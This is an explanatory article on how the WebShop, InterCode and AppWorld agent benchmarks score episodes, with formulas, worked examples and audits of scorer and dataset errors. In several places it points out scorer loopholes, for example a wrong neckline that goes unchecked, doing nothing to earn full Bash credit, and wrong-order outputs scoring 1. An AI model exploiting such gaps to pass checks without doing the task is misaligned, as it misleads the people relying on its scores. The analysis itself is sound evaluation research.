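Making the server more stable seems to have had a large effect. Before Pu and colleagues made these changes, similar training runs levelled off at about 47% task goal completion (the share of tasks whose final state passes every test). Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73–74%. This difference of about 26 points is larger than the effect of any single part of their training method that they tested (at most 17.4 points). But this was not a controlled experiment, and they could not tell how much of the gain came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer episodes.

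There is also no certain way to tell whether the agent or the server caused a crash. Wrongly attributing a crash to the server removes a real failure and makes the agent look better than it is, while the opposite mistake penalises behaviour that may have been fine. Pu and colleagues did not record how many episodes they removed, so the size of either error is unknown. They also did not repeat the training with every removed episode counted as a failure, which would have shown how much the rule mattered.

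Crashes raise the same problem when researchers test a finished agent. Pu and colleagues could not obtain the containers for five of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, and counted all five as failures. This can lower the score by at most one percentage point and prevents researchers from improving a score by leaving out inconvenient tasks. In AppWorld, faults would have a greater effect on scenario goal completion, which requires success on all three variants of a task. An otherwise perfect agent that lost 2% of its episodes to random crashes would complete 98% of the tasks but only about 94% of the scenarios.

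In all of these environments, the model's choices can vary from run to run. The last column of the table lists other reasons results might differ.

| Environment | Persistent state | Irreversible actions | Reset method | Sources of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Current page and selected options | Buying | New episode starts at the search page; the catalogue never changes | Prices and price limits at start-up, unless seeded |
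| InterCode (Bash) | Files throughout the container | Deleting or overwriting files | Git restores the original files | None built in; changes that git misses can carry over |
| InterCode (SQL) | 20 databases | Committed writes, which no task requires | None | None built in; stray writes make results depend on task order |
| InterCode (Python) | Function definitions, variables and installed packages | Overwriting or deleting files | Environment's own reset function | Versions of any packages the agent installs |
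| AppWorld | Interpreter variables and 101 database tables | Payments, messages and some deletions | New copy of the databases for each episode | Server faults, especially when many episodes run at once |

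## How does WebShop score a purchase?

When a WebShop agent clicks "Buy", a program counts the requirements that the purchase meets, then lowers the score if the product appears to be the wrong kind.

### The reward formula

Yao and colleagues define the reward as:

```
r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + [y_price ≤ u_price])
             / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)
```

*U* stands for the request and *Y* for the purchase. The symbol ∩ picks out what the two have in common, and the vertical bars count the items. The formula has four parts:

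- Attributes (`att`) are short labels for a product's properties, such as "long lasting". The agent never sees the labels and has to judge from the product's text whether it has the property.
- Options (`opt`) are the sizes, colours and similar choices that the request specifies. Some requests have none.
- The price term is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit in the request, and 0 otherwise.
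- The type multiplier (`r_type`) is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. It depends on how closely the purchase resembles the target, the product for which the crowd worker wrote the request.

Suppose a request is for a paraben-free, long-lasting lip gloss in the colour "merlot" for less than $50. It has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so each of the four requirements is worth a quarter of the reward.

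| Purchase | Attributes | Option | Price | Type multiplier | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target gloss in merlot, $20 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Met | 1 | 1 |
| The target gloss in the wrong colour, $20 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | Met | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Another gloss in merlot, long-lasting but with parabens, $60 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Not met | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| A hand cream with both attributes but no merlot option, $20 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | Met | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 |

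The formula weights all requirements equally, although a shopper who is allergic to parabens would care much more about avoiding them than about getting the right colour. It also gives a lot of partial credit when a request has few requirements. If a request has one attribute and no options, any product of the right type within the price limit earns at least half the reward.

The agent can earn the full reward by buying a product other than the target, if that product's labels and options match the request. Many products could satisfy a request for a red shirt, for example.

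### Where the hidden attributes come from

Labelling over a million products by hand would have been very expensive. Yao and colleagues instead had a program collect phrases from the product texts, and then checked the phrases:

1. The program joined each product's title and description and listed the pairs of neighbouring words.
2. It scored the pairs with TF-IDF, a standard measure that favours phrases that are frequent in some texts but rare in the rest. A pair such as "for the" would score low because it is common everywhere.
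3. The researchers read the 200 highest-scoring pairs for each product category and removed the unusable ones.
4. They assigned the remaining phrases to products as attributes.

To be usable, a phrase had to state what a product is, what it is like, what it contains or what it is good for. "Dry skin" passed because a cream can be good for dry skin. "Oz ml" and "men women" failed because they don't describe properties, and "hair color" was too vague. This left 670 attributes, and the average product has 3.1 of them.

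Labelling takes little work with this method, but the labels depend on sellers' wording. If one seller writes "long lasting" and another writes "stays on all day", a search for common word pairs may label only the first product. The manual check can also introduce errors. Yao and colleagues note that reviewers may know more about some kinds of products, such as sports goods, than others, such as makeup.

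The attributes are the tags that crowd workers saw when they wrote the requests. The workers ticked a box for each tag they had used, and the reward formula counts only the ticked ones. A worker could also mention a detail from the product's title, such as a shirt's neckline, but a detail without a box would not count as an attribute.

### The product-type multiplier

Very different products can share attributes and options. In Yao and colleagues' example, butter and plant-based meat may both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO" and come in a pack of two. Without the multiplier, an agent could buy the meat for a customer who wanted butter and still get most of the reward.

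The program measures resemblance mainly by comparing the nouns and names in the titles of the purchase and the target. It also checks whether the products belong to the same categories. Yao and colleagues distinguish WebShop's five broad categories from Amazon's narrower ones, such as "Wrinkle Pads & Patches" within skin care.

The formula in their appendix cannot be right, however. It sets the multiplier to:

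- 0 if the titles have no nouns or names in common
- 0.1 if the overlap is below 0.1
- 0.5 if the overlap is above 0.2 and both categories match
- 1 otherwise

Under this formula, an agent that bought exactly the right product would get at most 0.5, because the target's title overlaps perfectly with itself and both of its categories match. An agent that bought a less similar product could get 1. This looks like a misprint. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more plausible version, in which the multiplier is 0.5 if the overlap is at most 0.2. That version does not use categories.

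Recorded scores suggest that neither formula is quite right. *webshop state reward pairs*, a dataset on the website Hugging Face, lists WebShop item pages with the value of each part of the reward. It also gives the title overlap and the results of two category checks. Three of its entries are enough to test both formulas:

| Request and product | Title overlap | Category checks passed | Recorded multiplier | Appendix formula | 2025 formula |
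|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lounge pants; lounge pants of the requested brand | 1.00 | Both | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coaxial cable; a pack of coaxial cables | 0.15 | One | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Popcorn salt; flavoured popcorn | 0.125 | Neither | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The appendix formula gives the wrong value for the pants and the popcorn, and the 2025 formula gives the wrong value for the cables. All three entries fit a rule in which the multiplier drops to 0.5 only if the overlap is at most 0.2 and both category checks fail. The appendix formula contains the same conditions in reverse, so it is probably missing a negation.

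The multiplier can lower a score heavily because it uses the target's title, which the agent may never see. One worker had to buy a "lead free bracelet birthday cake jar candle" and chose a birthday candle in a tin. The reward was 0.03. The multiplier must have been 0.1, even though the worker did buy a candle, because a single match would have earned far more with a multiplier of 0.5 or 1. Yao and colleagues present this as an example of impatience, since the worker searched once and bought the first product they opened. Impatience explains the wrong choice, but the score was so close to 0 because the two titles had few words in common.

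### Why Task Score and success rate can disagree

WebShop results usually include both the success rate and the Task Score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100. The two numbers can rank the same two agents in opposite orders:

| Agent | Rewards | Task Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 on every task | 75 | 0% |
| B | 1 on 60% of tasks, 0 on the rest | 60 | 60% |

Agent A might always find the right product but never select the colour. Its Task Score would be higher than Agent B's, but none of its customers would get what they asked for. Agent B is more useful to someone who can easily return a wrong purchase.

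The simplest agent that Yao and colleagues tested, the rule baseline, uses the whole instruction as its search query and buys the first result without selecting any options. It scored 45.6 and succeeded on 9.6% of tasks, so 36 of its points came from purchases that did not fully match the request.

Yao and colleagues compared this baseline with an agent that had learned by imitating human shoppers. The agent normally chose its clicks at random, favoring the buttons it rated as more likely. When they made it always click the highest-rated button instead, its Task Score fell from 60.6 to 45.1, slightly below the baseline's. But it still succeeded on 24.9% of tasks, more than twice as many as the baseline. Its score was probably lower because an agent that always takes its first choice can get stuck going back and forth between two pages. It then buys nothing and gets 0, whereas the baseline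 always buys something and often gets partial credit.

Training with rewards can also raise the Task Score without raising the success rate. When Yao and colleagues trained the imitation agent further with reinforcement learning, its Task Score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, while its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent got better at matching attributes, type and price, but its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9 out of 100. This makes sense because the training maximised the average reward, which includes partial credit. But the fall in the success rate is too small to mean much, because the imitation agent's rate varied by about 2.4 points between training runs.

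### The results from 2022

Yao and colleagues tested their agents and human shoppers on the same 500 requests. The agents' results are now mainly of historical interest, but the human results are still useful for understanding the scorer.

| Shopper | Task Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation agent | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation agent with reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
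| Average workers | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Selected experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The imitation agent combined two small language models. One learned to write search queries and the other to choose buttons, both from 1,012 human shopping episodes. The agents fell furthest behind the experts in selecting options, where the experts scored 73.9 and the imitation agent 45.2.

The human shoppers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Yao and colleagues chose 13 workers who had averaged a reward above 0.75 on five trial tasks, and classed the top seven as experts. Eight of the 13, including five experts, took part in the final evaluation. The figure for "average workers" covers all eight, so it probably overstates what a typical worker would achieve.

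The best worker scored 87.4 and succeeded on 69.5% of tasks, while the worst scored 45.8 and succeeded on 10%, almost the same as the rule baseline. Yao and colleagues attribute many failures to impatience. Less successful workers often searched once and bought the first product they opened, even if it lacked the requested option, while experts went back and searched again.

The workers also had instructions for scoring well, which were to look for options that matched the request almost word for word and to ignore evidence from product photos. In one example, a photo seems to show blue ankle socks, but the socks don't count as a match because the product's text doesn't mention the colour. The experts' success rate of 59.6% therefore comes from selected, paid people who knew how the program worked. Ordinary shoppers might score lower and still be satisfied with what they bought.

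### What the Choice oracle shows

The Choice oracle, described earlier, tries every product and option that one search returns and buys whatever earns the highest reward. Yao and colleagues gave it queries from four sources:

| Source of the query | Task Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The imitation agent's search model | 94.5 | 84.2% |
| The unedited instruction | 94.9 | 85.4% |
| An expert's first query | 94.5 | 85.6% |
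| An expert's last query | 95.5 | 87.8% |

The source of the query made little difference. With queries from the imitation agent's own search model, the oracle succeeded on 84.2% of tasks, compared with 29.1% for the agent, so most of the agent's failures must have come from what it did with the search results. The experts' last queries were only 2.2 points better than their first, but this understates the value of searching again, because in about three-quarters of episodes the expert searched only once, which made the first and last queries the same.

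The oracle works with the results of a single search, and in 12% to 16% of tasks none of these products can earn the full reward. Those tasks may still be solvable with another search, since the target is always in the catalogue.

Lack of skill explains at most part of the gap between the experts and the oracle. The oracle also checks every result, which the experts did not do, and has access to the hidden labels. If two lip glosses are both paraben-free but only one has the label, the oracle will buy the labelled one, while a person has no reason to prefer it, however carefully they read both pages.

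### When the scorer is wrong

The scorer can reject a suitable product, which is a false failure, or accept an unsuitable one. In one apparent false failure from *webshop state reward pairs*, the request is for "some kosher sea salt" for less than $40, and the product is a bag of kosher sea salt for $6.99. The recorded reward is 0.5 because the product got credit for its price and type but none for the request's single attribute. Either the salt lacks a label it should have or the scorer checked for a property that the request does not clearly mention, and the agent could not have known about either problem.

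Options cause similar problems. Another request is for an easy-to-assemble table in "honey pine". The product is a set of pine tables with "Honey Pine" in its title. The colour is right, though a customer might object to getting more than one table. But the page has no colour button to click, so the set gets no credit for the option. It also gets no credit for being easy to assemble, and its reward is 0.33.

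False successes happen when a product matches the labels but not the request. One request in the dataset is for a large women's blouse with an "o neck" and short sleeves. The product is a short-sleeved top with a V-neck, according to its title, yet it gets the full reward of 1. The worker probably hadn't ticked the neckline as an attribute, so the scorer could not check it. An agent could ignore the requested neckline without losing any reward.

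These examples show that both kinds of error occur, but not how often. To check the scorer, Yao and colleagues rescored 100 purchases by average workers and 100 by experts by hand, without looking at the original scores. They used the same formula but gave credit for synonyms, such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". They gave no credit if the shopper had overlooked an exact match on the page, such as by choosing blue when cyan was requested and available.

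| Purchases | Automatic score | Manual score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workers | 74.9 | 76.3 | 0.856 |
| Experts | 81.5 | 89.9 | 0.773 |

The experts lost 18.5 points under the automatic scorer but regained 8.4 of them, almost half, when people did the scoring. This suggests that much of the apparent human error on WebShop is due to the automatic scorer failing to recognise synonyms.

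The scorer also seems to underrate good shoppers more than average ones. Experts outscored average shoppers by 6.6 points in the automatic scores but by 13.6 in the manual ones. Careful shoppers may be more likely to find suitable products whose descriptions use different words from the request, which the scorer misses. If the same is true of agents, WebShop understates the gap between strong and weak agents. With only 100 purchases in each group, the exact size of this effect is uncertain.

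Yao and colleagues conclude that the automatic score is a fairly close lower bound on actual performance, but their check supports this only for false failures. The manual rules added ways to earn credit and took none away for problems such as a wrong neckline. Purchases therefore could not easily lose points, and the check could not show how common false successes are. The check also compared average scores, not success rates. A single missing label affects success rates more because it turns a complete success into a failure.

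### Why use an automatic scorer at all?

People would judge most of these purchases better, but they could not score them fast enough for training. Yao and colleagues trained their agent with reinforcement learning for 100,000 steps in four copies of the shop at once, and it needed a reward each time it bought something. When they tested their agents on Amazon and eBay, they had to score the episodes by hand, and they used only 100 requests.

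The automatic scorer is also cheap to use. Yao and colleagues paid workers $0.15 per request, or about $1,800 for all 12,087, and each request can be reused in any number of episodes without paying anyone to judge the results. The scorer is more consistent than human judges, who might disagree about whether a cream that "absorbs quickly" counts as non-greasy.

A better program can partly solve the problem of synonyms. Three of WebShop's four authors, Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, revised the scorer in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment* to recognise synonyms and similar wording. The new version gave an average score of 87.7, compared with 81.5 from the original and 89.9 from people, which closed about three-quarters of the gap. The closer average does not prove that the individual scores are right, because a scorer that accepts looser matches may also accept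 more unsuitable products.

They also trained a language model to pick out attributes from product texts, which would reduce the manual work of adding new products. After training on 2,000 examples, the model was 72.2% accurate. With that error rate, it could help make WebShop larger but wouldn't make its labels more reliable.

Later papers do not necessarily use the revised scorer. Yang, Xiao and colleagues' 2025 paper still gives the original formula for attributes, options and price. It defines success as an exact match with the request's requirements, so an agent that buys the kosher salt still fails.

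## How does InterCode score commands, queries and programs?

WebShop's scorer depends on product labels, but most of InterCode's graders run code: the gold command for Bash and SQL tasks, and unit tests for Python tasks.

The Bash, SQL and Python graders can give partial credit, but Yang and colleagues report success rates, which count only episodes with a reward of 1. In one of their SQL examples the agent earns a reward of 3/7, which counts as 0 in the success rate. The published results therefore don't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, so the most important part of each formula is the condition for earning a 1.

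### Bash: output and file changes

The Bash grader checks the agent's latest output and its changes to files. As Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, explain, it runs the gold command in a second, identical container and compares the two containers. The reward has three parts:

```
reward = 0.34 × similarity of the two outputs
       + 0.33 × (1 − erf(number of mismatched file changes))
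       + 0.33 × (correct shared changes / all shared changes)
```

- **Output:** The grader compares the words in the agent's latest output with those in the gold command's output. The similarity runs from 0 to 1.
- **Mismatched changes:** Each change is a file path with a label: added, changed or deleted. A mismatch is a change that only the agent or only the gold command made. The error function, erf, turns the number of mismatches into a penalty, which is 0 for none, 0.84 for one and 0.995 for two.
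- **Shared changes:** If both changed the same file, the grader compares checksums to see whether the contents are identical. If they have no changes in common, this part is automatically worth its full 0.33.

The table shows the formula applied to two tasks. In one, the agent only has to return information, and in the other it has to append a line to a file, for which the gold command prints nothing.

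| Task | What the agent does | Output | Mismatches | Shared changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find information | Prints an answer with similarity 0.4 and changes no files | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Find information | Prints the right answer but leaves one stray file | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Find information | Prints the right answer but deletes 50 files | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
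| Append a line | Prints nothing and leaves the file alone | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Append a line | Appends the wrong line and prints nothing | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

These partial rewards don't reliably show how well the agent did. A wrong answer can score higher than a right answer that leaves a stray file behind. Deleting 50 files lowers the reward only slightly more than leaving one stray file, because the penalty is almost at its maximum after two mismatches. On the second task, an agent that does nothing scores higher than one that edits the right file incorrectly.

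Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights arbitrarily. They wanted to show that InterCode can handle complex rewards, and to give researchers a measure of how close an answer came to being correct. The success rate avoids the problem because all five episodes in the table count as failures. But an agent trained on the raw rewards might learn that doing nothing is fairly safe.

#### Does a full reward require an exact match?

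Yang and colleagues state that an agent earns 1 only if its output matches the gold command's output exactly. Their formula does not enforce this. It gives each word in an output a weight using TF-IDF, the measure that helped to find product attributes in WebShop, and then calculates the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. This similarity is 1 whenever the two outputs contain the same words in the same proportions, so some wrong outputs can earn full marks:

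- **Wrong order:** If the task is to list files from largest to smallest, a list from smallest to largest has the same words and a similarity of 1.
- **Repetition:** Printing the whole list twice doubles every word count but leaves the proportions unchanged.
- **Single digits:** In its standard settings, the software library that InterCode uses ignores punctuation, capital letters and words of one character. If the right output is "7 notes.txt", the wrong output "9 notes.txt" would also have a similarity of 1.

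The check on file changes has gaps too, because git ignores most file permissions. A gold command that only changes those permissions prints nothing and leaves no change for the grader to find, so an agent that does nothing would earn the full score of 1.

Git also ignores empty folders. One of the tasks that Westenfelder and colleagues ran is to remove all empty folders from a directory, so under InterCode's formula an agent could again succeed by doing nothing. The Llama model they tested wrote a command that would remove the folders, but it added another that deleted /dev/null, a special file that many programs need, and this corrupted the container.

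It is unclear how many of the 200 tasks these gaps affect. They matter most for tasks about sorting, small counts, permissions and empty folders.

#### The cost of checking

Of the agent's outputs, the grader uses only the latest, so an agent can lose points by checking its work. Suppose the agent appends the right line to a file and then displays the file to check it. Its latest output is now the file's text, while the gold command printed nothing. The output similarity is 0, the reward is 0.66, and the episode counts as a failure.

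With ReAct, the agent decides when to submit, so an extra command can spoil a finished task. This can't happen with "Try Again", where the episode ends as soon as a command scores 1. This difference may be one reason GPT-3.5 did worse on Bash with ReAct than with "Try Again", although Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### SQL: the right records in the right order

A database query returns a list of records, each with one or more values. The SQL grader multiplies the overlap between the agent's records (*A*) and the gold command's records (*G*) by a factor for their order:

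```
reward = (|A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|) × (τ + 1) / 2
```

The overlap is the number of records in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The order factor uses Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how well two rankings agree. To calculate tau, the program counts the pairs of shared records that the two lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in the opposite order, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and the order factor rescales these values to 1 and 0.

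Suppose the gold command returns the records a, b, c and d:

| Agent's records | Overlap | τ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| a, b, c, d, e | 4/5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| b, a, c, d | 4/4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| d, c, b, a | 4/4 | −1 | 0 |

The agent in the last row found every record but scores 0, while the agent in the first row missed one and scores 0.75. Penalizing the wrong order this way is reasonable if the question asks for a ranking, but the grader applies the same rule to every question. One InterCode question asks for each continent's ID, name and number of countries, and neither the question nor the gold command specifies an order. An agent that sorted the continents by number of countries would still fail.

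SQL doesn't guarantee the order of results unless the query contains an ORDER BY clause. Two correct queries can therefore return the same records in different orders because the database carried them out differently. *SQLoom* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to write SQL, uses a more sensible rule that considers order only if the reference query has an ORDER BY clause. It also rounds decimals to two places, so tiny differences in calculation don't matter.

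InterCode is equally strict about the values within a record. If the gold record is (29, "Ross"), then ("Ross", 29) earns no credit. Yang and colleagues defend this by arguing that the order of the values matters for many questions. But one extra column also reduces the reward to 0. If an agent adds each person's ID to a list of names and ages, none of its records match the gold records, even though every requested value is there.

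As in Bash, only the latest output counts. In the earlier example about a television series, GPT-3.5 found "Sky Radio" and then submitted. If it had listed the table's columns between those two steps, the grader would have compared that list with the gold answer and given it a score of 0.

#### Right answers from wrong queries

A wrong query can also return the right records by coincidence. For example, if a question asks for courses with at least four credits, a query for courses with more than four still returns the right list if no course in the database has exactly four.

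Fu and colleagues look for such errors with counterexample databases. Given two queries with the same result, their program copies part of the database and alters it. It might duplicate rows or insert values at a boundary, such as exactly four credits for a course. If the queries now give different results, they are not equivalent. The program tries up to ten partial copies, with at most 200 alterations each. InterCode runs each query on a single version of the database and has no such check.

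A high InterCode score shows that an agent can find answers in a database, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can write reusable queries. An agent can answer a question by looking up the channel number 700 and typing it into its next query, but that last query would be useless if the series moved to another channel. Fu and colleagues would count a query with a typed-in answer as an error because they want models to write queries that work in general. InterCode's instruction is only to answer the question, so working in steps is legitimate.

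### Python: the share of unit tests passed

The Python grader runs the unit tests that come with each MBPP exercise instead of comparing the agent's work with a gold command. The reward is the share of tests that the submitted function passes. A function that passes two of three tests earns 0.67 and counts as a failure.

Testing the submitted function avoids several problems of the Bash and SQL graders. The function can work in any way, as long as it returns the right values. The agent can also check its work freely, because the grader ignores whatever the interpreter last printed.

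The tests cover only a few cases, so an incorrect program can pass them. Suppose the exercise is to find the largest number in a list, and the agent's function starts from 0 and switches to any larger number it finds. If every number in the list is negative, the function wrongly returns 0, but tests that use only positive numbers would not reveal the mistake. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the tests by hand and also measuring their quality, for example by how much of the code they run.

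### Capture the flag: a hidden string

The grader for capture-the-flag puzzles is the simplest. According to the *2. Usage* page of InterCode's documentation, the correct flag scores 1 and an incorrect flag scores 0. An agent that gets through most of a puzzle but doesn't find the flag therefore scores the same as one that never starts.

The answer is also hard to dispute, because each puzzle has one flag and the score doesn't depend on which tools the agent used to find it. Zhu and colleagues recommend answers that are too complex to guess, and a long hidden string meets this condition even if the agent has several attempts. But a correct flag proves only that the agent obtained the string. It might have solved the puzzle as intended, found an easier way around it, or remembered a published solution.

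Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute helped to create, leaves out 22 of Yang and colleagues' 100 puzzles because they can't be solved without internet access. An agent in an isolated container could therefore solve at most 78% of the full set. The Inspect version allows three incorrect submissions by default before it ends a puzzle.

### How good are the Bash tasks?

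A grader that checks an agent against one gold command may reject a valid alternative. The gold command may also be wrong, in which case the agent has to make the same mistake to succeed.

Westenfelder and colleagues found both problems in InterCode's Bash tasks. They checked 224 pairs of instructions and gold commands by hand and judged 113 of them invalid, or 50.4%. Eleven were duplicates, and the other 102 had at least one of these errors:

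| Error | Pairs affected |
|---|---|
| The gold command doesn't do what the instruction asks, or doesn't run | 67 |
| The instruction is impossible or leaves out necessary information | 57 |
| The environment lacks a file, setting or utility that a valid command needs | 32 |

The numbers add up to more than 102 because 43 pairs had more than one kind of error.

Yang and colleagues' paper has only 200 Bash tasks. The other 24 pairs may come from a file of sample tasks that InterCode provides for trying out the environment. If so, between about 45% and 57% of the original 200 tasks would be invalid, depending on how many of the 24 were.

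This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' check that every gold command runs and earns a reward of 1, because the check compared each gold command with itself. A command that counts the wrong files would still match its own output. The check can reveal a broken environment or grader, but not whether a command follows the instruction.

Westenfelder and colleagues also found an error in the script that resets the containers. It made the folders in the agent's container and the gold command's container diverge over time, so a correct command could fail because it ran on different files from the gold command.

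#### Valid commands that the grader rejects

One task asks for the disk usage of the current directory. The gold command is `du -s .`, but a model might reasonably write `du -d 0 -h`. Both print the total, but the second includes a unit, so it might print "48K" where the first prints "48". The grader counts these as different words, so the model would earn about 0.66 for leaving the files unchanged, and the episode would count as a failure.

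To find out how common such rejections are, Westenfelder and colleagues wrote a second correct command for each of 300 tasks. This gave them 300 pairs of equivalent commands. They made 300 pairs that were not equivalent by matching commands from different tasks, and then tested several ways of telling the two groups apart:

| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run both commands and compare word frequencies, as InterCode does | 65% | 82% |
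| Run both and compare the outputs with a text-embedding model | 83% | 90% |
| Run both and have GPT-4 judge the outputs | 91% | 95% |
| Have GPT-4 judge the commands without running them | 51% | 76% |

A text-embedding model turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning, so it can match similar outputs that are worded differently. GPT-4 did even better, but only when it was given the outputs. A language model also costs more to run and may not always give the same result.

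InterCode's method rejected 35% of the equivalent pairs, even though this test accepted any similarity of at least 0.75 and InterCode requires a similarity of 1 for a full reward. However, Westenfelder and colleagues wrote their second commands to be different from the first. Agents may often write something closer to the gold command, so the grader probably rejects a smaller share of their correct answers.

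The test is a weaker check for false successes. Every method in the table rarely accepted non-equivalent pairs, but these pairs were easy to reject because their commands came from unrelated tasks. A harder test would include near misses, such as a correct list in the wrong order, which InterCode's method would accept.

#### The corrected tasks

Westenfelder and colleagues repaired 82 of the invalid pairs and removed the 11 duplicates and another 20 pairs they could not repair. They then added tasks based on Bash tutorials and books to bring the total to 300, each with two correct commands. The work took more than 100 hours. The resulting benchmark, InterCode-ALFA, also has a repaired reset script and a choice of graders.

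With the text-embedding grader, GPT-4 succeeded on 68% of these tasks with a single command, compared with 34% in Yang and colleagues' single-attempt test. The corrections can't explain the whole difference, because about a third of the tasks are new and the grader is more lenient. Still, the gap is large enough that low scores on the original tasks are weak evidence that a model is bad at Bash.

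### How good are the SQL questions?

InterCode uses all 1,034 questions in Spider's development set without changes, so it also inherits their errors. Estimates of how many there are differ widely:

- *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) found wrong gold queries for seven questions, or 0.7%, and describes this as a minimum.
- *R^3* (2024), which presents a system of cooperating agents, attributed 30.5% of 151 examples in its error analysis to wrong gold queries. This is about 46 questions, or 4.5% of the set.
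- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GBV-SQL*, found errors in 245 questions, or 23.7%.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The lower two are for wrong gold queries, such as one that returns only airlines with more than ten flights when the question asks for "at least 10 flights". Chen and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions and faulty data, such as stray spaces in one database's text that cause many gold queries to fail. Two graduate students classified the questions independently, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), and a third settled their disagreements.

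Chen and colleagues had an incentive to find errors in Spider because their own system had scored only 79.6% on it. They blamed Spider for 183 (87%) of the 211 questions their system failed, but found errors in only 62 (7.5%) of the 823 it passed. Some difference is expected, since a correct system fails when the gold answer is wrong. But people also notice an ambiguous question more easily after their own system has got it wrong.

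Without the 245 faulty questions, the system's accuracy rises to 96.5%. That implies 28 failures among the remaining 789 questions, although the paper reports 37 genuine failures. Either way, if the audit is roughly right, small differences between strong agents on Spider could depend more on how they handle faulty questions than on their skill with SQL.

These rates may differ slightly in InterCode. Yang and colleagues moved the databases from SQLite to MySQL, which can treat details such as capital letters differently. Also, because InterCode compares results, a wrong gold query does no harm if it still returns the correct result on the data. The query about airlines, for example, does so as long as no airline has exactly ten flights.

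*N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* also estimates that about 4.8% of predictions are wrongly marked as failures because Spider has only one gold query per question. This figure appears to be for a measure that compares the queries themselves. InterCode compares their results, which should avoid many of these errors, but its strict rules on order and columns introduce others.

#### Corrected versions of Spider

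*R^3* shares its corrections to the development set, which researchers could use in InterCode. Fu and colleagues published a larger set of corrections, Spider-Refined, but it is only for training. A language model flagged suspicious annotations, people reviewed them, and the researchers confirmed 378 problems. In 163 cases, the most common problem, the comparison of results had rejected a correct prediction. In another 71, the gold query returned extra columns that the question hadn't clearly asked for, and in 37 it left columns out. In InterCode, either column error would give a sensible answer a reward of 0.

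Switching to a newer dataset doesn't necessarily help. InterCode also supports BIRD, which is harder and has larger databases. Chen and colleagues checked a tenth of BIRD's development set and found similar errors in more than 30% of the questions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) also reports widespread errors in BIRD and in Spider 2.0, a successor to Spider.

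### How good are the Python exercises?

The evidence on MBPP is less direct. *MHPP* (2024), which introduces a harder set of programming problems, analysed the errors that models made on MBPP and attributed 18.82% of them to flaws in the exercises (10.59% to unclear descriptions and 8.23% to missing requirements or incorrect tests). These percentages are consistent with 16 out of 85 errors. The share of all MBPP exercises that are faulty could be much lower, since a model that solves most of them makes few errors.

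Faulty exercises like these make agents' scores too low, and weak tests make them too high. A corrected version, MBPP+, addresses both problems. *MAD-OPD* (2026) describes it as having 378 cleaned exercises, with about five times as many tests per exercise on average. A program generated the extra tests by altering existing inputs and by searching for inputs on which different solutions give different outputs. These tests catch mistakes that the original tests miss, such as stopping a loop one step too early.

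InterCode's 117 Python tasks use the original MBPP tests. If an exercise also appears in MBPP+, researchers could run the extra tests on the same submitted function without changing anything the agent sees. For Bash, they would need to correct the instructions, files and gold commands, and then run the agents again.

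## How does AppWorld check that a task was done?

AppWorld uses hidden, handwritten unit tests that inspect the apps' databases after the episode, along with the agent's answer if the user asked a question. InterCode also uses unit tests for Python, but they run the function that the agent submits.

The tests check the result, not the code, so an agent can complete a task in any way. An agent that settles three debts with a loop leaves the same records as one that makes three separate calls, so both pass. An agent can also fail after doing everything the user asked, for example by making an extra payment.

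*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses two terms from software engineering for these requirements. The postcondition is that the requested changes were made, and the frame condition is that nothing else changed. Collateral damage violates the frame condition, which is harder to test because an agent can make far more unwanted changes than wanted ones.

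### A payment task, test by test

In one AppWorld task, some of the user's coworkers still owe money for a work dinner, and the user wants the agent to request each person's share on Venmo. The task has four tests, which cover:

1. the agent's answer
2. which database tables changed
3. whether the agent edited or deleted any existing payment requests
4. whether the new requests match the expected shares

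Suppose Ana owes $20, Ben owes $25, Cal owes $20 and Dee has already paid. Going by Abrich's description of the tests, they should treat these episodes as follows:

| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Sends the three correct requests | Passes |
| Asks Ben for $52 | Fails test 4 |
| Sends the three correct requests and one to Dee | Fails test 4 |
| Sends the three correct requests and deletes an old one | Fails test 3 |
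| Sends the three correct requests and texts Ana about hers | Fails test 2 |
| Sends the three correct requests, then sends Cal's again | Passes |

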